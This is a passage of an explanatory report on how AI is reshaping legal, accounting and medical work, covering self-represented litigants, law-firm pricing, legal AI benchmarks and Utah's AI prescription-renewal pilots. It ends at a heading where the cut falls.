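The law usually requires a licensed clinician to prescribe a drug, but people can represent themselves in court and companies can employ their own lawyers. Law firms can therefore lose work to their clients as well as to cheaper competitors. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) found that many more people in the United States are going to court without a lawyer, but they found no clear sign that companies there had moved legal work in-house by 2024. Revenue at the largest law firms grew by 13 per cent in 2025.

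All three researchers work for micro1, which produces some of the legal AI benchmarks they cite. Their findings on courts, employment and revenue come from other data.

### Hire a lawyer, act alone or give up

In the study's model, a person with a legal problem picks whichever of these three options has the best expected result. AI makes it easier to act alone by reducing the effort of drafting documents.

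Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80 per cent of the time. Someone acting alone wins 40 per cent of the time and puts in work worth $2,000, or $500 with AI. The best choice depends on how much the claim is worth.

| Value of the claim | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,250 | Give up | Give up |
| $1,250–$5,000 | Give up | Act alone |
| $5,000–$7,500 | Act alone | Act alone |
| $7,500–$11,250 | Hire a lawyer | Act alone |
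| Over $11,250 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

Lawyers lose only the claims worth $7,500 to $11,250, the smallest they used to handle. The claims worth $1,250 to $5,000 are new cases, and they may create work for lawyers because the other side will often hire one.

### More people in court without a lawyer

Zhang and colleagues counted federal civil cases in 89 court districts. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of cases in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022. It had reached 16.8 per cent by the 2025 fiscal year.

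They used prisoners' petitions as a comparison group, since a new filing fee or a change in a court's record-keeping should affect both kinds of case. Relative to these petitions, self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or by 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because about nine in ten already represented themselves, so their rate had little room to rise. Their rate fell slightly, which makes the estimate larger. Without a comparison group, the rise since 2022 is 5.2 points.

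The details suggest AI played a part. Almost all of the increase came in 2024 and 2025, as ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 40 million to 490 million. The increase was largest where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, for example, 38 per cent of plaintiffs had no lawyer in 2025, compared with an average of 26 per cent before 2023. Small-claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, did not rise. But other gradual changes could fit this timing too.

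It is less clear that lawyers lost work. Cases in which one side had no lawyer grew by 86 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but cases with lawyers on both sides also grew by 21 per cent, though they were still 3 per cent below their 2019 level. Households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services was 12 per cent above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, though most of that gain dates from 2021. Many of the new litigants would probably have given up without AI.

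The model also leaves out any effect of AI on people's chances of winning once they go to court, but Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

### When a company does its own legal work

A company has to decide whether to do each kind of legal work itself or buy it from a law firm. Doing it in-house means paying a fixed cost every year for people who know the subject, however little work there is. The company breaks even when the number of jobs per year reaches

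*q* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

where *F* is the fixed cost, *p* is the law firm's price per job and *c* is the additional cost of each job done in-house. The table uses invented figures for reviewing contracts.

| | Fixed cost | Law firm's price | In-house cost per contract | Contracts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $120,000 | $1,000 | $400 | 200 |
| AI makes in-house reviews cheaper | $120,000 | $1,000 | $200 | 150 |
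| Law firms also cut their price | $120,000 | $600 | $200 | 300 |
| AI also cuts the fixed cost | $40,000 | $600 | $200 | 100 |

A company with 180 contracts a year would start reviewing them itself in the second row, go back to a law firm in the third, and bring the work in-house again in the fourth. Whether work moves in-house or to law firms therefore depends on whether AI helps clients or law firms more.

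Luis Garicano, the economist who developed the knowledge hierarchy, argues that AI may help clients more than specialists. Zhang and colleagues say his 2026 paper suggests that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift work to client organisations. Brookings' *Fall 2026 BPEA Agenda* (2026) lists the paper as *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization*.

The argument builds on Garicano's earlier work. Specialist knowledge takes years to acquire, so it is worth acquiring only if the specialist can use it often. Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, found that more lawyers work in specialised firms where the legal market is larger, mainly in fields that involve disputes. A company that faces one patent dispute a year cannot keep a patent litigator busy, but a law firm with fifty such clients can. Garicano writes on his research page, *ai research and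 policy*, that AI is pushing the cost of using specialised knowledge towards zero. If so, a company no longer needs fifty disputes to justify having the knowledge, much as in the last row of the table.

How far this goes may depend on whether a firm can separate one task from the rest of a job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that when a job's tasks separate easily, AI takes over some of them and the job narrows, but otherwise AI helps the person do the whole job better. A company might therefore bring document review in-house, since it separates easily from the rest of a case, but still pay a law firm to run the trial.

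### Have lawyers moved to their clients?

Lawyers moved in-house mostly before generative AI. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019 and 29.0 per cent by 2024. Part of the earlier rise may come from a 2013 change in how the survey classified industries. Industries that used more AI did not hire more in-house lawyers than others.

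This is weak evidence against Garicano. The employment data end in 2024, when AI could do far less legal work by itself than it can now. Companies might also use AI to take back work from law firms without hiring more in-house lawyers. And a company that uses AI in its factory may not use it in its legal department.

Law firms' income from business clients is a more direct test, because it should fall if clients do more legal work themselves. Adjusted for legal prices, that income was 2 per cent above its earlier trend in 2024 and 5.5 per cent above in 2025. Either clients had not taken back much work by then, or new work had more than replaced what they took.

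Companies may soon do more of their own legal and consulting work instead of sending it to outside firms. An adviser quoted in the trade publication Lawyers Weekly (*Law firms squeezed as in-house teams learn to do more with less*) says legal departments now ask of a piece of work, "why are we sending this out at all?" IPWatchdog's *Insourcing of Corporate IP Work in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that AI tools will favour in-house work on patents and other intellectual property, if the tools work as their makers hope. Birjandi and Zadeh, writing in ProMarket, predict the same shift for economic consultants, who process data and estimate damages for lawsuits. They think total demand for consultants will probably fall and some of the jobs will move to clients. These are forecasts, and some come from people with services to sell.

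### How a firm can lose work and raise its prices

When a company buys legal work, it can choose between a premium firm and a cheaper one. AI may make the cheaper firm good enough for more jobs. Zhang and colleagues show that the premium firm may then do better to raise its prices rather than cut them.

Suppose a premium firm charges two groups of clients the same hourly rate. Clients facing a hostile takeover need 40 hours of work and will pay up to $1,500 an hour. Clients with ordinary contracts need 60 hours and will pay up to $1,000 an hour, because a cheaper firm could do the job almost as well. Each hour costs the premium firm $500 to provide. Then AI improves the cheaper firm's work, and the clients with ordinary contracts will pay the premium firm no more than $800 an hour.

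| Hourly rate | Hours sold before | Profit before | Hours sold after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 100 | $30,000 | 100 | $30,000 |
| $1,000 | 100 | **$50,000** | 40 | $20,000 |
| $1,500 | 40 | $40,000 | 40 | **$40,000** |

Before AI, the firm does best by charging $1,000. Afterwards, it does best by giving up the ordinary contracts and charging its remaining clients $1,500, which means it sells 60 per cent less work. Makers of branded drugs have sometimes raised their prices for the same reason when cheaper generics arrived.

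This result holds only if the clients who leave are more sensitive to price than those who stay. Zhang and colleagues suggest this could happen because clients may forbid their law firms to use AI on confidential or very valuable matters, which may also be the matters for which they most want a premium firm. The researchers have no data on which clients forbid AI, so this part of the model is untested.

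A firm's average hourly rate can also rise when no client pays a higher rate. If it bills 40 hours at $1,500 an hour and 60 hours at $800 an hour, the average is $1,080. If it then loses half of the $800 hours, the average rises to $1,200.

### More revenue from the same hours

The 2025 figures partly fit this account. Revenue at the 100 highest-earning American law firms rose by 13 per cent. At the 50 of those firms in a Thomson Reuters sample, billable hours rose by 0.1 per cent and rates by about 9 per cent. Midsize firms, which charge much less, had roughly 5 per cent more billable hours in the second half of the year. Thomson Reuters reports that corporate clients have been moving routine and moderately complex work to cheaper firms.

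However, the pricing effect alone cannot explain why the largest firms are earning more. In the example, raising the price limits the premium firm's losses, but its revenue still falls from $100,000 to $60,000 and its profit falls by a fifth. The largest firms' 13 per cent revenue growth must therefore have another cause, such as more high-value work or clients' willingness to pay more for the same service. AI could also be letting lawyers do more per billed hour, which would keep hours flat even if clients were buying more.

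Much of the movement between firms also began before generative AI. By 2022, large firms' hours were 12 per cent below their 2019 level in patent litigation and 5 per cent below it in tax. Zhang and colleagues found no systematic evidence that hours fell faster after 2022 in the fields where AI scores best, though they could compare only a few fields.

Among 41 large law firms, those with lower revenue per lawyer used AI more, according to a survey of their associates. Firms in the top group for AI use averaged $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom group. Firms that compete on price may have more reason to adopt AI, but the link between revenue per lawyer and AI use is fairly weak and does not show that AI won these firms any work.

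If routine work continues to leave the premium firms, their associates have more to lose than their partners, because associates do most of that work. Some of the lost jobs would reappear at midsize firms, probably at lower pay. The distinction between kinds of firm may not last, though. Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession argues that the boundaries between law firms, alternative providers and in-house departments are rapidly disappearing.

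### How much legal work can AI finish?

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, built the Legal Agent Benchmark to test whether AI can complete a piece of legal work from start to finish. In one task, the model reads a set of contracts from a company up for sale, finds the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and writes a report for the lawyers on the deal. The model passes only if its report meets every item on a checklist.

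In October 2026 the leading model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks, up from about 7 per cent in May. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one possible reason companies have not brought more work in-house. On micro1's own LegalReasonBench, no model completed any matter in full.

The share of tasks that AI passes can understate how much of the work it did, because missing a single requirement fails the whole task. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) covers a revised version of Harvey's test from November. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, fully passed 27 per cent of the tasks but met 96 per cent of the individual requirements. Suppose a task has 35 requirements and a model has a 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each one. The model would meet all of them only 27 per cent of the time, but would miss just over one on average.

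A lawyer could quickly add one missing point to a report, but finding the omission may mean rereading the contracts, and someone must still take responsibility if the report is wrong. A company with an experienced lawyer on staff could therefore use AI for such work sooner than a company without one. A model that nearly always misses something is much more dangerous for a person acting alone.

The scores need some caution, partly because two other AI models do the marking. The results also include no human lawyers, so they do not show how often an associate's first draft would pass. Claude Fable 5.2 is among the strongest general models but fully passed only 5 per cent of the tasks, so the score may depend partly on how well a model copes with the format. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 14.2 per cent in July on a separate version of the test.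 That version uses different software and marking, so the difference between the two versions' scores does not measure progress.

Cost is unlikely to hold companies back. Gemini 4 Argon took about half an hour and cost $10.55 per task. Another model, Muse Ember, passed 25 per cent of the tasks for 12 cents each. The most expensive law firms charge over $1,000 an hour, so even a draft that needs an hour of checking could save a client money.

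### Why accounting may respond differently

Zhang and colleagues expect their argument to apply to accounting too, but people can't drop a required tax return the way they can drop a weak legal claim. Cheap AI tax advice therefore brings in few new cases, and most people who use it to do their own returns would otherwise have paid an accountant or used tax software. In the earlier table, accountants would lose the $7,500–$11,250, and no one would gain the $1,250–$5,000.

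Companies need bookkeeping and payroll every month, which easily justifies the cost of doing them in-house, and many companies already do. Earlier software reduced the work of accounting clerks, and AI is more likely to have a similar effect on these jobs than to move more of the work in-house.

A company listed on a stock exchange can't take its audit in-house, however good its AI is, because an independent firm must check its accounts. It can only change auditors or ask for a lower fee. The main risk for audit staff is therefore that their own firm will automate work such as matching transactions to invoices and bank records, which has traditionally taken up much of juniors' time.

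Whether AI gives more help to junior or experienced accountants probably depends on how easy its mistakes are to see. If software puts a payment in the wrong month, the totals may still balance. An experienced accountant who knows the client may notice the error, while a junior may approve it. If the software flags uncertain entries, the junior has a better chance of catching the mistake.

### What a smaller graduate intake means

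The number of graduates that large law and accounting firms recruit each year depends partly on how much work clients want and how many juniors leave. A smaller intake therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is replacing juniors, though people often treat it as a sign of that.

Suppose an accounting firm has 3,000 juniors, and a third of them leave or are promoted each year. It must hire 1,000 graduates a year to keep the number steady. If more juniors stay put because the job market is weak, and only 28 per cent leave or are promoted, the firm needs 840. Its intake falls by 16 per cent, although it has as many juniors as before and AI has replaced nobody. This matters now because, as the payroll records showed, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs.

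| Main reason for hiring fewer graduates | Work for clients | Number of juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Falls | Falls |
| Fewer juniors leaving | Steady | Steady |
| AI doing juniors' tasks | Steady or rising | Falls |

The best measure of work for clients is the number of audits, deals or lawsuits, adjusted for size. Billable hours are less reliable because AI can reduce the hours a job takes, which makes demand look weak. Moving junior work to a cheaper country would look the same in the table as giving it to AI, so the comparison should also include a firm's overseas staff.

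Total billable hours at large American law firms grew by 1.9 per cent in 2025, so weak demand would be a poor explanation if these firms generally recruited fewer people that year. Weak demand would be a more plausible explanation at the very largest firms, where hours barely grew even though revenue rose by 13 per cent.

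## Does the need for an accountable human protect expert jobs?

A law or accounting firm that automates its juniors' tasks still needs a qualified person to sign the result, and many professionals expect this to protect their jobs. They give four reasons: the law requires a licensed person, someone has to pay or face punishment when advice is wrong, clients prefer a human, and a human catches the machine's mistakes. Some of these reasons have stronger evidence than others, but none determines how many hours the human has to work. Utah let AI start renewing prescriptions in 2026. A doctor's name is on every renewal, but under the state's plan doctors would eventually check only 5 to 10 per cent of them.

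### What the law requires

Besides ordinary licensing laws, some newer laws require a human decision even where AI could make one. Since January 2025, health insurers in California have needed a licensed clinician, not just software, to decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy by itself, although therapists may still use it for paperwork. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee and override them.

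These rules specify who must decide but rarely set a minimum time for the decision. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, states that lawyers remain responsible for checking AI's work and that those who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. A lawyer who uses AI to produce a contract in half an hour instead of three hours is therefore just as responsible for it but can bill for only a sixth of the time.

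A signature rule also protects jobs in the tier that signs documents but not in the tier that drafts them, because a partner's signature satisfies the rule whether an associate or an AI system wrote the document. In medicine, the protection may extend to nurse practitioners in states where they can prescribe without a doctor.

### Who pays for a mistake

In American malpractice law, a patient generally must show that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonable colleague would have, and that this caused harm. Courts have not accepted AI as an excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

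But the party that pays for bad advice does not have to be an expert. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company with enough money or insurance can compensate a client even if no professional saw the advice.

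Insurers are moving both to exclude AI errors and to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A firm whose policy has this exclusion has a reason to keep a professional whose malpractice cover still applies. Armilla, a Canadian company, has sold cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London since 2025. If such cover becomes cheap, firms will have less need of a professional as protection against the cost of mistakes.

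### Do clients want a person?

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people answers to medical questions. They told some people that the answers came from a doctor, others that they came from AI, and others that they came from a doctor using AI. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. They were also slightly less willing to follow it.

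Schneiders and colleagues (2025) found less resistance to AI advice in law. In *Objection Overruled!*, people were more willing to act on legal advice from ChatGPT than from a lawyer when they did not know the source, and about equally willing when they did.

Nobody in these experiments had to pay or wait for the human. The growing number of Americans in court without a lawyer suggests that many people choose to go without an expert when they have to pay or wait for one. In Utah, having AI renew a prescription costs the patient $4, according to Medical Economics (2026), while the same company charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. The company's co-founder calls repeat use "off the charts" but has given no figures, and patients who try the service are probably keener on AI than most.

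Clients who want a human may not insist on the most expert one. A worried patient may be happy with a nurse who uses AI, which would favour the middle tier. But a company facing a hostile takeover will probably still want a partner. Juniors gain least from the preference for a human, since many clients never meet them.

### Do experts catch AI's mistakes?

The early trials were discouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, but on its own it scored far higher than they did.

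GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials found ways for doctors to get more out of AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), the doctor and the AI system each reached a diagnosis separately, and then the AI pointed out where they disagreed. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested a Google model on hard published cases and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most likely diagnoses.

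| | Doctors with ordinary resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44% | 52% | 59% |

AI helped the doctors in the two later trials, but AI alone scored highest in all three. In Everett's trial, the gap between AI alone and doctors using AI was small enough to be chance. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) similarly found that across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did beat both when the person alone was better than the AI.

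Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer knows more than the AI, which favours senior people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists with different levels of experience to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level got about 80 per cent right. With wrong ones, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 45 per cent, so even the most experienced were wrong more often than not.

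AI has since improved much faster than doctors, and in the study described earlier Microsoft's system easily beat generalist doctors on very hard cases. The argument that a human will catch the AI's errors is getting weaker for any problem that someone can write down completely. It is stronger when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, such as how ill a patient looks or that a client is hiding something.

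### How Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with power to suspend state rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

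*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the AI may renew 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The AI checks pharmacy records for a newer prescription, then asks if the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit standard guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

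The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the doctors' role in three phases. Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
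| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later extended the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to phase two, and the office must approve the move. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

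### How often doctors agreed with the AI

Reports of how often doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI range from 69 to 99 per cent, because they measure different things.

At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. That figure came from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals. In that study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 per cent of cases.

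In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91 per cent of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the AI's recommendations. Doctors agreed that they needed to see 69 per cent of the cases the AI passed to them. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

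| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **AI passed the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The best single figure for safety is 91 per cent, because it measures how often one doctor, working normally, would have signed what the AI proposed. The 97 per cent figure is a looser measure, since the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had objected and so could only raise the score. But the second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of those cases, so doctors disagree about many of the objections. When cases passed to a doctor are included, the first doctor agreed with the AI's decision in about 85 per cent of all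 requests.

All these figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has since begun an independent review. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, outside testers found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients had benefited.

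Agreeing with doctors also doesn't guarantee that AI is right. The office notes that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of renewals after only a brief look at each patient's recent results. AI could match that standard and still miss things a careful doctor would find.

Utah set a stricter standard for its next pilot, in which Legion Health uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy will let the AI issue renewals without prior review only after doctors have agreed with it more than 98 per cent of the time. Doctronic's early results would not have met that standard on either measure.

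### The medical board objects

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed, and they had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the service. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

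The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and reminded the board that its role was advisory. That was a fair answer about phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to phases two and three. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that would preserve doctors' oversight.

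Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, and they could not stop the pilot. But some of their worries were specific, and the state made the pilot more cautious in response. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. It also proposed extra questions before each renewal of a blood thinner, and regular doctor visits for patients on several riskier drugs. Flecainide and the sedative butalbital have since come off the list, and the board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

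### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots that could eventually provide care or medication without a human reviewing each case (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The most ambitious is from Nolla Health, whose AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne. It analyzes photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to questions, then chooses from a list of treatments that doctors approved in advance. It can prescribe only topical treatments, and it must turn away children, pregnant women and anyone with severe acne.

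In a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, doctors will review each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The next 500 patients will receive their prescriptions without prior review, and a doctor will check the issued prescriptions every day. After that, doctors will check a sample each week. The pilot runs until October 2027.

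The other two pilots had not begun by 8 October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which is normally a physiotherapist's job. The state also signed contracts with two large healthcare providers, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

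Acne is a small part of medicine, but diagnosing it and choosing a cream is the kind of routine advice that general practitioners and nurse practitioners give. Nolla hopes its app will leave dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer. If the app works, dermatologists would keep their harder cases and the tier below them would lose some easy ones.

### The same role with fewer hours

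Utah's results allow an estimate of how much doctors' time a signature requires. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to handle a renewal from scratch and one minute to check one the AI has prepared. These times are assumptions, but the shares of requests come from the pilot.

| Arrangement | Doctors' hours per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Doctor handles every request | 83 |
| Doctor handles 280 in full and spends a minute on each of the other 720 | 35 |
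| Doctor handles 280 in full and audits 5% of the other 720, at five minutes each | 26 |
| The same audit, after the AI stops passing on the 87 cases that did not need a doctor | 19 |

A doctor is responsible for all 1,000 renewals in every row, but the work falls by up to three-quarters. The last row is realistic, because Doctronic's other founder has said the company can make the system less cautious.

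The time saved depends on how carefully doctors check. If each of the 720 reviews took the full five minutes, the AI would save the doctor no time. An audit is a much weaker safeguard than a review. The first doctor wanted more information in 65 of the 720 cases the AI would have renewed. A random audit of 36 cases would catch about three of them, and the other 62 patients would already have their medicine.

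The audit in the third row would have little effect on doctors in general. If renewals take up a tenth of a doctor's week, it would save about 7 per cent of the week. A doctor who handles only renewals for a telehealth company would lose two-thirds of the work unless requests tripled. Some increase is likely, since about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and may be going without their medicine now.

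Something similar may happen with whole consultations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025), a Google system interviewed actors playing patients and drafted a diagnosis and plan, which a primary care doctor then approved or changed. Supervising the AI took doctors less time than seeing patients themselves took in earlier research. The system also did better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who prepared cases for a supervisor under the same rules. In such a clinic, the people who used to prepare cases may lose their jobs while the supervising doctor stays employed.

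### If the company carries the risk

Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, but at first the company's terms of service suggested otherwise. In its May memorandum, the office found that the terms denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure themselves against AI's mistakes or show they can pay for them.

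The doctor named on the renewal has more protection, because under the agreement the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance to patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". An injured patient could still sue, but a doctor takes less professional risk by signing a renewal in this pilot than by signing an ordinary one.

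The doctor who first prescribed the drug has even less of a role and may not know about the renewal. The company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although the renewal appears in a shared database.

If companies and insurers take on the liability, they will probably want a few senior experts to write the rules, audit samples and handle the exceptions. They will have little reason to pay for anyone to read each case. This would benefit those few senior experts and the owners of the AI.

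### When the signer takes the blame

In other cases the human may have all the responsibility and little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its maker.

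In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, though people are generally bad at watching a machine that almost always works.

A professional who signs off on AI's work could end up in the same position. Someone who checks 720 renewals at a minute each spends 12 hours looking mostly at correct answers. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), members of the public acted as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56 per cent when no AI was involved and 73 per cent when the radiologist had overruled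 an AI that flagged the bleed. Professionals therefore have a legal reason to go along with the AI, which makes them less useful as a check.

If the signature is only a formality, an employer will want the cheapest person whose licence satisfies the law. That might be a newly qualified lawyer or a nurse practitioner. The lower licensed tiers would then gain jobs, but those jobs would carry more risk, offer less chance to learn and probably pay less than their current work. The German managers described earlier thought human review was important, but that does not show how much time or authority they would give the reviewer.

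### When the law changes

Utah's approach depends on temporary waivers, and the state cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Regulators could respond differently under another administration or after one serious injury.

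Utah is already considering permanent rules. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, mentions about 40 proposals for new pilots. One long-term option is to license AI much as states license doctors. The FDA would evaluate the AI, which would then go through a supervised "digital residency". In Congress, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had approved it and the state allowed it. Illinois and California have moved the other way, so states may differ widely for some time.

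A law can also give a different person the authority to sign off. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. Letting pharmacists approve longer renewals with AI's help would be a smaller step than licensing the AI, and it would keep a person involved.

| Who answers for routine advice | Tier it favours |
|---|---|
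| A licensed person must review every case | Everyone with the licence, including recently qualified people |
| A licensed person audits samples and handles exceptions | A smaller number of seniors |
| A company and its insurer | The few seniors who write the rules, and the AI's owners |
| A less specialised professional, with AI's help | Nurse practitioners and pharmacists |
| A licensed AI system | Seniors, for as long as they handle cases AI can't |

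These rules mostly favour people who already have a licence. None of the rules requires an employer to hire someone who is still working towards one.

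## If juniors are not hired, where will senior experts come from?

A firm that stops hiring juniors may not notice a shortage of seniors for years, because most of its seniors stay and it can recruit others from rivals. If every firm does the same, nobody trains the next generation of seniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms have already been hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. Economists have recently built several models of what might follow, and in some of them the shortage corrects itself.

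### How juniors pay for their training

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 training an associate, whose work is then worth $160,000 a year to any firm. To recover the cost, the firm has to pay the associate less than $160,000, say $130,000. But a rival that spent nothing on training can offer $150,000. The first firm must match the offer or lose the associate, so it recovers little of what it spent.

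Becker argued that trainees pay for such skills themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. But few graduates could afford the full cost of becoming an expert, and banks are reluctant to lend against a skill they can't repossess. So juniors mostly fund their training by producing more than they earn, and the difference covers the time seniors spend teaching them. *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a first-year associate whose firm charges clients $400–600 an hour for contract review.

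AI can now do much of that review. Firms used to accept the risk that a rival would poach their trainees because the trainees did useful work in the meantime. If AI does that work instead, firms still run the risk but get much less in return.

### Where the number *e* comes from

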